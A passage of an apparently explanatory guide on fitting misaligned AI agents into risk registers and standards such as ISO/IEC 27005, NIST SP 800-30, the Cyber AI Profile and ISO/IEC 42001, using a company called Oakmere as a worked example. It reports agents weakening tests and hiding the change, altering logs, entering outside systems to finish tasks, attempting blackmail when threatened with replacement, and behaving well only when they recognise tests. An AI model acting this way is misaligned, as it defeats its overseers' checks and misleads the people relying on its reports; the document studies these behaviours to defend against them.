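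NIST warns that an organisation implicitly accepts a risk while it waits for a planned fix. Oakmere's engineers need until 1 December to remove the write access, and until then the shared fault could cost more than the tolerance allows. The chief executive could sign a temporary exception but instead suspends the agent's deployments until the work is finished. Engineers will review and deploy its code themselves, which will slow releases for a few weeks.

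## Extending cybersecurity and insider-risk standards

Few of Oakmere's customers or auditors will read its whole register. They want to know whether the company follows security standards they recognise, so the lead has to fit the agent risks into those standards. A compromised agent fits quite easily because an attacker is behind it, but most of the standards need an addition before they cover a misaligned agent.

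### ISO/IEC 27005 and what a task rewards

ISO/IEC 27005 is international guidance on managing information security risks. Companies often use it alongside ISO/IEC 27001, the standard that auditors certify them against. The 2022 edition uses risk scenarios, so Oakmere's entries are already in a suitable form.

The guidance offers two ways to find scenarios. In the asset-based approach, the assessor lists the company's assets, their weaknesses and the threats to each. In the event-based approach, the assessor starts with the sources of risk, then works out their goals and how they could achieve them. Sources can be human, environmental or technical, but those with goals are typically people or groups, such as criminals, activists and employees with a grudge.

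A misaligned agent is a technical source, but unlike a failed power supply it works towards a result. The event-based approach can handle that if the assessor stops looking for a motive and looks at the task. Oakmere adds this to its method:

For an AI agent acting without instruction, the risk register entry should leave the motive blank and list the result that the agent's task rewards, the unwanted ways the agent could reach that result with its current permissions, and the controls that would stop each one.

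The payments agent's instructions reward an empty queue at the end of the day. The lead can think of three unwanted ways the agent could empty it. It could split large invoices, which is already entry A7. It could also mark awkward invoices as duplicates, or mark them as paid without paying them, and nobody had thought of these two before. Both would leave suppliers unpaid, and suppliers complain quickly, so the lead relies on the ordinary accounts checks to catch these problems.

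This takes less than an hour for each agent, but it finds only the goals that someone can infer from the task. Training may have given the model other goals that don't appear in its instructions, so Oakmere still needs sources such as Anthropic's eight pathways for ideas. Because ISO/IEC 27005 is guidance and its lists are examples, a company can add a source of risk without departing from it.

### SP 800-30 and whether a model has intent

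NIST's SP 800-30 sorts threat sources into four groups: adversarial, accidental, structural and environmental. The adversarial group ranges from a lone outsider to a nation state and includes trusted and privileged insiders. Assessors rate each adversary's capability, intent and targeting (how closely it focuses on the organisation). For the other three groups, they rate only the range of effects, because nobody is trying to cause harm.

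Oakmere's lead tries the adversarial form on A2, in which the coding agent weakens a failing test so that its task counts as finished. The lead can easily rate capability, because the agent programs well and can edit the tests. Targeting means little for an agent that already works inside the company.

Intent is the hardest to rate because SP 800-30's scale combines how much damage an adversary wants to do with how much it cares about detection. At the bottom of the scale, the adversary wants to disrupt or deface the organisation's systems and doesn't care who notices. Near the top, it wants to undermine critical work and takes great care to stay hidden. In A2, the agent was trying to get a test to pass and the damage was a side effect, so its intent belongs below even the lowest level. But if it left the change out of its summary, it also did something typical of the higher levels, and no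 single rating can describe both.

There is a reasonable case for rating intent anyway, because investigators infer a burglar's motive from what he did, and many models also write out their reasoning. But even the investigators of the Hugging Face attack said only what the motive "seemed" to be, and Oakmere would have far less material. A rating also has to hold until the next review, and an agent can behave differently in two identical runs or after somebody changes a line of its instructions.

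Guessing also does harm. If the lead enters "very low" because there is no evidence of hostility, the estimated likelihood falls, and people may overlook the entry. Moving A2 to the accidental group is no better, because assessors usually judge accidents by how often they have happened and can assume that an accident won't adapt to a new control. But if Oakmere locks the test files, the agent may look for another way to get a pass.

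*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. SI stands for "super intelligence", a term that some recent NIST publications use where earlier ones had "AI". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The definition covers misaligned agents and many mistaken ones, and organisations can apply it without determining which kind they have. It excludes compromised agents, so somebody still has to check what the agent had read before it acted. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies add that it may also apply to deployers.

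Oakmere therefore adds a third form to its SP 800-30 assessment, for agents that act without instruction.

| SP 800-30 field | Oakmere's replacement | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Capability | The agent's reach, and the skills it has shown in tests or real work |
| Targeting | Triggering conditions | Situations that make the action more likely, such as a task the agent can't finish with its permissions |
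| Intent | Response to obstacles | What the agent does when a control blocks it |

The last field has four levels, which are Oakmere's own invention:

- At level 0, the agent stops and reports the problem.
- At level 1, it repeats the same request.
- At level 2, it tries another route.
- At level 3, it tries another route and hides the attempt.

Engineers can look for these behaviours in logs. The agent in AISI's test that edited its earlier activity after somebody challenged it would be at level 3. Oakmere's lead finds 50 occasions on which a control blocked the coding agent. It stopped and reported the problem 47 times and repeated its request three times, so the lead records level 1 as the highest level observed. The agent never tried another route in those 50 cases, but by the same shortcut as for the 2,000 clean tasks, it could still do so up to 6% of the time (3 ÷ 50). It could also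 have reached a higher level unobserved, because an agent that hid its attempts well would look just like one that never made any.

### CSF 2.0 and the Cyber AI Profile

The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 is less specific to people. It has 106 subcategories, each describing one outcome, and many apply to software as much as to staff. One outcome is that the organisation manages identities and credentials for "users, services, and hardware". This plainly includes an agent's credentials, but the framework doesn't cover what is different about agents.

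Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, set out to supply that detail. Their draft, NIST IR 8596, goes through the subcategories and adds advice wherever AI makes a difference. It has three focus areas:

- **Secure** is about protecting the AI systems an organisation uses, along with their data and suppliers.
- **Defend** is about using AI for the organisation's own security work, such as sorting alerts.
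- **Thwart** is about resisting attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails.

All three of Oakmere's agents come under Secure. If the security team bought an agent to sort alerts, that agent would come under both Secure and Defend.

Each subcategory has a separate priority in each focus area. Priority 1 is high, 2 is moderate and 3 is "foundational", which Megas and colleagues say doesn't mean low. They describe the priorities as subjective, based on experience in the field and expert judgement, and expect organisations to change them. The numbers don't reflect how difficult the work is.

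The draft doesn't have a separate part on agents, but several subcategories bear on them.

| Subcategory | Priority under Secure | Advice in the draft | Oakmere's addition for a misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV.RR-02, roles and authority | 3 | Make a person responsible for an AI system's actions | Also name who can stop the agent and who can accept its risks |
| ID.RA-03, threats | 1 | Consider uncertain autonomous behaviour, such as somebody manipulating a model into running code | Record uninstructed actions as a threat even when nobody has manipulated the agent |
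| ID.RA-07, changes | 2 | Expect that even a small change may bring risks that only testing can reveal | Treat a vendor's model update as a change, and test it before restoring full access |
| PR.AA-01, identities | 1 | Give AI systems their own traceable identities | Do the same for every helper agent |
| PR.AA-05, permissions | 1 | Give agents only the permissions their role needs, under separate policies | Prevent an agent from changing its own permissions or its monitoring |
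| DE.CM-03, activity of staff | 2 | Monitor how staff use AI tools | Monitor how agents use tools as well |
| DE.CM-09, software and its environment | 1 | Track what AI systems do, because they can write and run their own code | Look for altered logs and missing reports, whether or not there is an attacker |

The assumption that insiders are human is clearest in DE.CM-03, where the insider is an employee who might paste secrets into a chatbot and the AI is only the tool. ID.RA-03 comes closest to covering misalignment, since it warns that AI systems aren't perfectly predictable. But its example of autonomous behaviour is manipulation, and its example of unpredictability is a system that gets unfamiliar input. An agent that understands its input and then tampers with a test fits neither example well.

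The priorities could also mislead a company with agents. Under Secure, the draft gives priority 1 to separate credentials, but priority 3 to deciding who is accountable for an autonomous system and to incident plans for AI. A company that followed this order strictly would issue credentials to an agent before deciding who was accountable for it. Oakmere moves accountability and incident plans up to priority 1 because its assessment found that the incident plan didn't mention agents.

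Under another subcategory, ID.AM-03, the draft recommends separating network traffic into four groups by source: staff, ordinary automated jobs, internal AI systems, and outside traffic. Oakmere can do this with little extra work once each agent has its own identity. The separation would help early in an incident, when nobody yet knows whether a person or an agent is making the strange requests.

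### What 1,400 comments changed

NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for an online meeting on 5 May, reports that the draft received more than 1,400 comments. A significant number concerned agents. Some commenters wanted a separate section on agents, some wanted examples throughout, and others wanted changes only to selected subcategories. NIST prefers the last option. It argues that a separate section would be harder to apply alongside the rest, and that examples throughout would give agents too much weight in a document about all kinds of AI.

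NIST's choice is sensible for a general security team, which will look up credentials and find the advice on agents there. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether the profile covers misalignment, because the relevant parts will be scattered through it. Oakmere's table above is one way to collect them.

The essay's list of possible measures is much more specific than the December draft. It includes extra approval for sensitive operations, transaction limits, short-lived credentials and records that are hard to tamper with. NIST also suggests written procedures for several kinds of incident, including "unintended autonomous actions". After an incident, staff would recheck the agent's behaviour before restoring its access. Most of the named threats still involve an attacker, such as someone who hijacks an agent's goal through a malicious prompt. Goals that drift without an attacker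 appear only among the questions for discussion.

Commenters also asked for more on zero trust, an approach in which no user, device or program is trusted by default and the system checks every request. It is fairly well suited to misaligned agents, because the system can refuse access to a file without knowing why an agent requested it. However, zero trust can't catch harm an agent does within its legitimate permissions. The coding agent is allowed to edit the product's code, and a check on each request won't distinguish a good edit from a backdoor.

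NIST planned to publish the next version, the initial public draft, during 2026, and warns in the preliminary draft that the profile may change significantly before it is final. Anyone using the preliminary draft in December 2026 should first check the project page for a later version, and should give the date of the version they used. Oakmere tells customers that it has "used the December 2025 preliminary draft" rather than complied with it, because nobody can comply with a draft that has no final requirements.

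*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft NIST guide to attacks and defences from November, bases its categories on the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It can help Oakmere with A8 and A9, where an outsider tricks an agent, but it is little use for an agent that nobody has attacked. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The abstract uses the new term "SI" throughout, so it is worth searching NIST's site for "SI" as well as "AI".

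### Control overlays for one agent and for many

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls that can achieve the outcomes described in the Cyber AI Profile. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular situation by adding, removing or adjusting controls. In December 2025, NIST was developing a series of overlays called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). Megas and colleagues list the planned uses as generative AI, predictive AI and agents, both single-agent and multi-agent systems. As with the profile, a deployer should check the project page for the current versions before relying on them.

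The division matters because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of agents. Three agents have at most 6 one-way links between them (3 × 2), and 30 agents have at most 870 (30 × 29). An engineer can review six links in a morning, but a company with 870 needs rules about which agents may communicate.

Oakmere can't wait for finished overlays, so it adjusts some existing controls itself.

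| Control | Present scope | Oakmere's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| AC-4, information flow | Data moving within and between systems | Include messages that agents leave in shared places, such as a bug tracker |
| AC-5, separation of duties | Duties of different individuals | Count all agents on one model as a single individual |
| AC-6, least privilege | Users, and processes acting on their behalf | End the agent's permissions when the task ends, even if the agent is still running |
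| AU-9, protection of logs | Unauthorised access, changes and deletion | Never authorise an agent to change the logs of its own actions |
| CM-3, control of changes | Changes that the organisation reviews and approves | Include changes the vendor makes to the model |

The payments agent needs the adjustments to AC-6, AU-9 and CM-3 even if it works alone. AC-4 and AC-5 become important when agents exchange information or check each other's work. The coding agent counts as a multi-agent system because it can start helper agents.

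AC-6 refers to processes acting "on behalf of" users, which is an awkward phrase for misaligned agents. Most people would take it to mean that the process is doing what the user wants, but an agent that enters a supplier's system to finish a task has the user's permissions without the user's agreement. Under the adjustment, the permission expires whether or not the agent is acting on the user's behalf, so the organisation does not have to settle that question.

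### Treating agents as insiders

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) propose that the US government treat its AI models as insiders. The researchers, from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, focus on sensitive work, including on classified networks. They report that GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform, has more than 1.3 million users.

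Their argument starts from the US government's definition of insider threat, under which an insider can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". An insider therefore only needs to have authorised access and do something damaging with it. An AI model can meet both conditions whether or not it has anything like an intention, so this definition can be applied to AI models even though SP 800-30's intent scale can't.

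Pistillo and colleagues match behaviour that researchers have seen in experiments with existing kinds of insider harm:

| Harm | In the memo | At Oakmere |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, a deliberate disclosure | A model reports its organisation to outsiders without telling it | No entry |
| Spill, an accidental disclosure | A model makes a mistake with restricted information | A9, if the support agent gives out records in error |
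| Sabotage | A model tampers with a task or system | A1 and A2 |
| Theft | A model copies itself to an outside computer | No entry, because vendors host the models |

The gap in the leaks row is useful to Oakmere's lead. None of the agents has an email account or a reason to write to a journalist or regulator, so the lead adds no entry for now. The lead will need to revisit that decision if an agent gets an email account.

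Pistillo and colleagues also describe behaviour that would make any of these harms worse, such as quietly gaining more access, lying, or disabling oversight. They point out that many insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the teams that enforce them may not cover AI models. Like Martin and Mercer, Oakmere can fix the definition by replacing "person" with "entity" and adding "including an AI agent" to make the scope explicit.

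Pistillo and colleagues go too far in their memo when they call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Many of their examples come from experiments, and they accept that models won't necessarily behave that way in real use. They also suggest that models may be a higher risk than staff, because insider programmes already cover staff. The lack of a programme does make a risk worse, but comparing the two risks also requires knowing how often models and people do harm. Apollo Research carries out the kind of testing that the memo recommends, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

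Even so, a company can use much of the extensive practical experience in insider programmes if it looks at each stage separately.

#### Vetting

Before hiring someone for sensitive work, an organisation checks their job history, references, debts and criminal record. A new model version has almost no history to check. The closest equivalents are the vendor's test results and the version's record with other customers, which the deployer usually can't see. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial testing in the setting where the model will work. For Oakmere's coding agent, this could mean working in a test copy of the product on a task it can finish only by breaking a rule.

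A big advantage of testing over an interview is that Oakmere can repeat a test hundreds of times. If 300 runs show no misconduct, the usual calculation puts the upper bound on the misconduct rate in the tested situation at 3 ÷ 300 = 1%.

The disadvantage is that the agent may behave differently under test. Suppose it would break the rule in 2% of real cases, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would then break the rule in only 0.2% of test runs. The chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.998^300, or about 55%, compared with 0.98^300, or about 1 in 430, if it couldn't recognise tests. A clean result is therefore much weaker evidence of good behaviour when the agent can recognise tests. People also behave well at interviews, so vetting officers rely on records from years when the candidate had no interview in mind. Oakmere should likewise give more weight to randomly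 chosen real tasks.

#### Access

Even vetted staff see only what their jobs require. Companies can be much stricter with agents, because an agent can request a new credential every 20 minutes without tiring. Oakmere gives the coding agent access to one repository at a time and revokes that access when the task ends.

Approving a model version differs from clearing an employee because the company may start 50 copies of the model that afternoon. Suppose a flaw shows up in one task in 10,000. An employee who did ten tasks a day would run into it about once in four years, but Oakmere's coding agent, which does 40,000 tasks a year, would run into it about four times a year. An approval should therefore state how many copies may run at once and how many tasks they may do before the next review.

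#### Continuous evaluation

Insider-risk teams watch for changes in a person's behaviour and circumstances. Pistillo and colleagues want models to be monitored continuously too, with a way to block harmful actions promptly. Companies can monitor an agent more closely than would be decent with a person, but the logs will contain information about staff and customers that needs protection.

Oakmere repeats the vetting whenever the model version changes, because an update can change an agent suddenly, whereas an employee usually changes gradually and colleagues may notice. If the vendor gives 30 days' notice, Oakmere has time to do this before the switch.

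Insider programmes also depend on sanctions. Under control PS-8 of SP 800-53, an organisation disciplines staff who break its security rules. Most employees want to avoid losing their jobs or going to prison, but an agent has no salary or reputation to lose, and a warning in its instructions may or may not affect what it does. In some experiments by Anthropic, the threat of replacement was one of the factors that prompted models to attempt blackmail. Oakmere therefore can't rely on deterrence, and its controls have to work even if the risk of being caught doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

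Insider-risk teams also try to help people who are under pressure, for example from debts or a dispute with a manager, before they do damage. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks make agents more likely to break rules, so, as a rough equivalent, an engineer who sees a coding agent fail the same task five times should take the task away.

#### Offboarding

When employees leave, the organisation closes their accounts and takes back their keys and computers. Pistillo and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and how to contain the model, revoke its authority and review what happened. Oakmere lists four such behaviours: changing a test to get a pass, altering a log, using someone else's credential, and starting an unmonitored helper. It suspends an agent that does any of these until the agent's owner and the security lead have reviewed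 the case.

The administrator has to revoke any keys the agent leaves behind and confirm that they have stopped working, which took 40 minutes in Oakmere's live check. The agent's scheduled jobs and helpers have to stop as well. Somebody should also check its saved notes and any messages in shared places, because in AISI's test, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left. Before deleting anything, the administrator copies the logs and the version number for the investigation.

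A model can come back under another name more easily than a dismissed employee can. For example, Oakmere might remove the coding agent and then buy a scheduling tool that runs on the same model version. The disqualification should therefore name the model version as well as the agent.

One of the memo's human cases is Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for the city of San Francisco, who had legitimate administrative access to its fibre-optic network and denied others control over parts of it. To prevent a similar lockout, a company should ensure in advance that no agent is the only holder of an administrator's credential. Otherwise, it would need the agent's cooperation to remove the agent.

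Oakmere is too small to have an insider-risk team, so it adds agents to the checklist that managers already use when staff join, change jobs or leave. The checklist covers access and offboarding well but does not cover deterrence, and managers need the engineers' help to vet agents.

### What a list of components misses

All of these standards encourage people to make lists: of assets, sources, controls or insiders. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that engineers use to find accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led its development. It has four steps:

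1. Decide which losses matter, and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each part, which commands they can give, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe.
4. Ask what could cause each of those unsafe cases.

In the third step, the analyst considers four possibilities: nobody gives the command, somebody gives it when it would do harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or not long enough. Oakmere's lead tries this on the command to stop the payments agent, a command everyone had regarded as safe.

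| Possibility | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | The duty engineer sees odd payments but assumes that finance is dealing with them |
| The command itself does harm | A false alarm stops the agent on the day a supplier's final deadline expires |
| Wrong time | The stop comes after the bank has accepted a payment but before the agent has marked the invoice as paid, so the agent pays it again after a restart |
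| Too short | Somebody restarts the agent while the malicious invoice is still in the queue |

The double payment wouldn't appear in a list of faulty components, because the agent, the bank connection and the stop control all work. If the stop interrupts a whole batch, the agent could repeat payments up to the $50,000 daily limit. Oakmere changes the restart procedure so that finance staff compare the queue with the bank's records before the agent restarts.

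The drawing from the second step also shows a problem with information. Once a week, finance staff compare the bank statement with the company's invoice records. In A7, the agent creates three false records and then makes three payments that match them, so the weekly check would pass. Someone reviewing a list of controls would find that staff carry out the check every week, but the drawing shows that the records they use come from the agent they are supposed to be checking. Finance staff now compare a sample of payments with the documents that suppliers sent.

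STPA doesn't estimate likelihood, so each case it finds still has to go through the register's calculations. It can also take weeks for a large system. Oakmere uses it only for commands that move money, deploy code, delete data or stop an agent. The results also depend on how accurately the analyst has drawn the system. OpenAI's agents used a service for installing software as a message board, and a drawing of the system as its designers meant it to work would not have included a line for those messages.

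## Extending AI management standards

Security standards deal with threats to a company's information and systems. AI management standards are broader, because they also cover how a company decides to use AI and how that use affects customers and the public. Oakmere follows one such standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but isn't certified. A large customer has now asked for a certificate, so the lead has to work out where an auditor would expect to find the nine agent entries.

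### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, the set of policies, roles and routines a company uses to control its AI. ISO says it is designed for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI products, so it suits an ordinary deployer. Its structure matches that of ISO/IEC 27001, so a company with both can combine their internal audits and management reviews.

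Four of the requirements directly concern risk registers. They apply as follows to A1, in which the coding agent adds a way around the login check.

| Requirement | What the company does | Oakmere's result for A1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Identifies and estimates its AI risks, then compares them with its own criteria | The register entry |
| Risk treatment | Chooses a response and the controls it needs | Engineers write the login code themselves, and a person approves each deployment |
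| Impact assessment | Works out what the AI system could do to people and society | A criminal could use the stolen records to defraud customers |
| Statement of applicability | Lists its controls and gives reasons for using or leaving out each one in the standard's annex | Deployment approvals, event logs and checks on the model's vendor |

Hyperproof, which sells compliance software, explains that the statement of applicability follows from the risk assessment. The annex contains 38 controls, including event logs, monitoring and supplier management. None specifically covers an agent's permissions or how to stop an agent, but companies can add their own controls. Oakmere adds its deployment approvals, daily payment limit and stop procedure.

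A security team is unlikely to have done an impact assessment before. In A9, the support agent gives a stranger other customers' records, and Oakmere counts the cost of investigators, lawyers and lost business. If the stranger is a customer's violent former partner looking for an address, the worst harm falls on that customer, whose loss Oakmere hasn't counted. *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, by the law firm CMS, covers a separate standard that gives guidance on these assessments.

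The impact assessment has to cover a system's intended use and its foreseeable misuse. A5, in which the coding agent enters another organisation's system to finish a task, fits neither very well, because nobody intended it or misused the agent. The lead adds a third heading for uninstructed actions and lists the other organisation among the parties at risk.

CertPro's *ISO 42001 Risk Management* lists what auditors expect in each register entry, including a named AI system, existing controls, an owner, and scores for likelihood and impact with the reasons for them. CertPro sells compliance services, so its list is better evidence of what auditors tend to ask than of what the standard requires. Oakmere already records nearly all of this, except the likelihood of a deliberately hidden change, which A1 gives as "unknown". Oakmere's tolerance already has a rule to judge unmeasured risks by the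 possible loss alone, so the lead can show the auditor that rule and shouldn't make up a score.

CertPro adds that auditors check whether the treatment plan matches the statement of applicability. If the plan listed deployment approvals as the response to A1 but the statement left them out, the auditor would probably ask whether anyone was carrying them out.

### What a certificate shows

A certificate shows that an outside auditor found that the management system met the requirements. Auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records. They don't have to revoke an agent's credential or plant a harmful change, so Oakmere could have earned a certificate while its sandbox was open to the internet.

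The standard also lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. If Oakmere's leaders had set their tolerance at $20 million and accepted the $12 million shared fault in writing, the auditor could have found that the company complied. Two certified companies may therefore accept very different risks from the same agent.

A certificate covers only a stated scope, which may be one product or one office. The support agent's vendor has sent Oakmere a certificate instead of the documents the lead requested. The lead asks whether the certificate covers the support agent, when the last audit took place, and whether Oakmere can see the statement of applicability. Good answers could help a control score 2 on Oakmere's scale, but not 3.

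Even so, the certificate is better evidence than a sales presentation. To get it, the vendor had to assess its risks, assign responsibilities and correct the problems that auditors found, and the auditors will normally come back each year.

### A method from ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment but leaves most of the method to the company. ISO 31000 offers a general method for any kind of risk and defines risk the same way Quinn and colleagues do. ISO/IEC 23894 keeps the structure of ISO 31000 and adds advice specific to AI. The assessment firm Schellman recommends ISO/IEC 23894 as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 are both guidance, so companies don't get certificates for following them.

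Under ISO 31000, an organisation first sets its scope and risk criteria. It then identifies risks, analyses them, compares them with the criteria and treats the ones that are too high. Throughout, it consults the people affected, monitors the results and keeps records.

Oakmere did some of this in a different order, estimating its losses before its leaders set a tolerance. This is a weakness, because leaders who already know that a risk could cost $12 million may be tempted to choose a limit that allows it. Oakmere's leaders seem to have resisted, since they chose a limit of $1 million and had to suspend the coding agent's deployments as a result. At the next review, they should confirm the tolerance before they see new estimates.

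ISO/IEC 23894 also has an annex of common risk sources, including complex environments, lack of transparency, level of automation and immature technology. Level of automation fits agents well, and Oakmere covers it in its autonomy field. But none of the listed sources covers an agent that works towards a result nobody wanted, so Oakmere still needs the method it added to ISO/IEC 27005, which starts from what the agent's task rewards.

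### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and free, and it groups the work into four functions.

| Function | Purpose | Register work |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies, roles and tolerance | Inventory of agents; appetite and tolerance; risk owners; rules on who can stop an agent or accept a risk |
| Map | Understand the system, its setting and its possible effects | Reach map; scenarios; first estimates of likelihood and impact |
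| Measure | Test the system and track its risks | Live checks; the review of 2,000 tasks; planted changes; key risk indicators |
| Manage | Set priorities, respond and recover | Responses; residual risk; signed acceptances; stopping and restarting agents |

NIST first asks for estimates of likelihood under Map rather than Measure, so a lead can write down a rough estimate early and correct it after the tests. Govern applies throughout, so the table does not show the order of the work.

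A company that uses both frameworks can keep one register for them. NIST publishes a crosswalk that matches parts of its framework to clauses in ISO/IEC 42001. For example, the clauses on risk assessment and treatment correspond to the part of NIST's framework where a company decides how much risk management it needs, based on its risk tolerance. NIST worked from the final draft of the standard, so the lead should check the clause numbers against the published version.

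NIST wrote the framework before most companies used agents, and each function has gaps as a result. Govern covers the roles of people who work with AI but has nothing specific on one agent giving a task to another. Map describes a system mainly by its purpose and outputs, such as predictions, recommendations and decisions. A company could therefore describe the coding agent's purpose accurately without noticing that its token gives it access to every repository.

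The Measure function has no specific metric for how often an agent acts outside its authorised scope, so Oakmere adds the number of unsanctioned actions and the number of tasks reviewed. NIST also asks companies to consider how they will track risks that current methods can't measure, and the "unknown" in A1 belongs under that item. The Manage function includes a way to override or deactivate a system that isn't behaving as intended. For an agent, this has to cover its helpers, scheduled jobs and any code it has already deployed.

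Khoo and colleagues make the broader criticism that the NIST framework sets out clear principles but doesn't cover specific technical measures for finding and managing risks. The criticism is fair, but a company could use the framework's four functions to organise the work and get the technical measures elsewhere.

NIST is revising the framework. The White House has told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but removing them would not help with agents. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page listed a profile for generative AI and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, but no profile for agents. NIST appears not to have published one by December.

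### NIST's agent guidance up to December 2026

NIST has done much other work on agents. In January, its *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* listed among the security risks models that "pursue misaligned objectives" even without an attacker. In February, its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* introduced a programme to help agents operate securely for their users and work with one another. Most of what NIST had published for deployers by December concerned identity and incidents.

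The identity work began with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper that proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. After more than 600 responses, NIST published ten principles on 27 October, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have an identity separate from the people it works for, but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions.

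One of the principles is to keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. This should also help with misaligned agents, as zero trust does. However, the threats Biometric Update lists are mainly impersonation, stolen credentials, permissions that grow over time and prompt injection. NIST acknowledges that current technology can't fully meet every principle, and it hasn't yet published its practical guide. Oakmere can replace a 14-month-old token that never expires without waiting for the guide. As NIST pointed out in August, many of these problems have troubled identity management for decades.

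The incident guidance is the October document from NIST, NSA and CISA that defines "SI control incidents". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises its ten practices, which run from preparation to reporting, and predicts that these voluntary practices will become a benchmark for reasonable conduct and influence contracts and insurance questionnaires. Organisations should expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes frequently. They should also record near-misses, use models from a different family to cross-check the facts of an incident, and test new controls before restarting an agent, for example by replaying the incident. At Oakmere, the engineers could run a recorded sequence of the coding agent's actions in a test copy to see whether the new control blocks it.

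ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the practices as guidance for frontier AI developers. Critics think this leaves other companies exposed. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga points out that the practices cover monitoring of the model, its surrounding software, the host computer and the network, but omit the identity systems and access tokens through which a deployed agent does most of its work.

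The article recommends collecting evidence from the systems the agent acts on and treating the agent's own account of its actions as a claim to be checked. The vendor holds the logs of Oakmere's support agent, but Oakmere can get evidence from the logs of its own customer database. The article also recommends keeping such logs long enough to check them after a late notification. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and a victim that kept logs for only 30 days would have had no relevant logs left by then. The author's company sells security services, but longer log retention is sensible regardless.

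MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Until that second part exists, deployers will have to write most of their own plans for responding to a misaligned agent.

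### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority already has a governance framework specifically for agents. It recommends giving each agent as few tools as possible and requiring a person's approval at checkpoints triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour or limits set by the user.

Oakmere's approval rules cover high stakes and reversibility but not unusual behaviour. If the payments agent tried to pay 300 small invoices in a day instead of the usual 48, every payment could pass the existing checks as long as the total stayed under $50,000. The lead adds a rule that pauses the agent when the number of payments is more than double the daily average. In its case study of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, the authority also recommends running the emergency stop on a separate system that the agent can't tamper with.

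In May 2026, Singapore hosted an international meeting on AI safety, and the work that followed produced ten principles for managing agents:

- least privilege
- traceable identity
- auditability
- tests before deployment
- resistance to attack
- stability when several agents work together
- assurance while the agent runs
- the ability to interrupt it
- legibility, so that people can understand its decisions
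- human oversight.

The experts involved also divided up the responsibilities. The developer should build a stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning, and the deployer should decide when to use it. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs should be able to reverse the agent's effects. Oakmere's contract with the support vendor does not cover reversal, so the lead raises it before the renewal.

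The experts drew many of their practices from AI companies' own documents and described the findings as exploratory. The principles from ordinary computer security, such as least privilege, are the most mature. Those for several agents working together still need a lot of research. Human oversight is also harder than it looks. Several AI companies have warned that people stop reading approval requests when they get too many. Anthropic found that experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often, but also interrupted them more often. Oakmere should therefore track how often its engineers interrupt agents, as well as how long they spend on each approval.

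### What a list of controls leaves out

The ten principles acknowledge a large gap in their controls. The controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that work as engineered and effectively pursue misaligned goals.

Many companies will build their risk registers backwards, starting from a list of recommended controls. They will write an entry for each problem the controls prevent and mark it as dealt with once the control is in place. Such a register may have no entry for a misaligned agent, or may list its residual risk as much too low.

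In a hypothetical estimate for A2, the coding agent would weaken a failing test 20 times in ten years without any new control, 15 times by mistake and 5 times to get a passing result. The company installs a monitor that compares the agent with its own past behaviour. The monitor stops 80% of the mistakes but none of the other cases, because the agent has weakened tests since its first week and the monitor treats that as normal. That leaves 8 events, 3 mistakes and all 5 of the others, but a lead who applied the 80% to all 20 would record only 4.

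Other controls have similar limits. A misaligned agent may recognise a pre-deployment test and behave well during it. Research by Anthropic suggests that the agent's written reasoning may also be an unreliable guide to why it acted.

The gap is smaller for controls that don't depend on recognising the agent's goal. These include narrow permissions, daily limits and an independent stop mechanism, although somebody still has to notice a problem before using the mechanism. A company that adopts the ten principles will therefore reduce much of its misalignment risk even without an entry for it, but it won't know how much risk remains.

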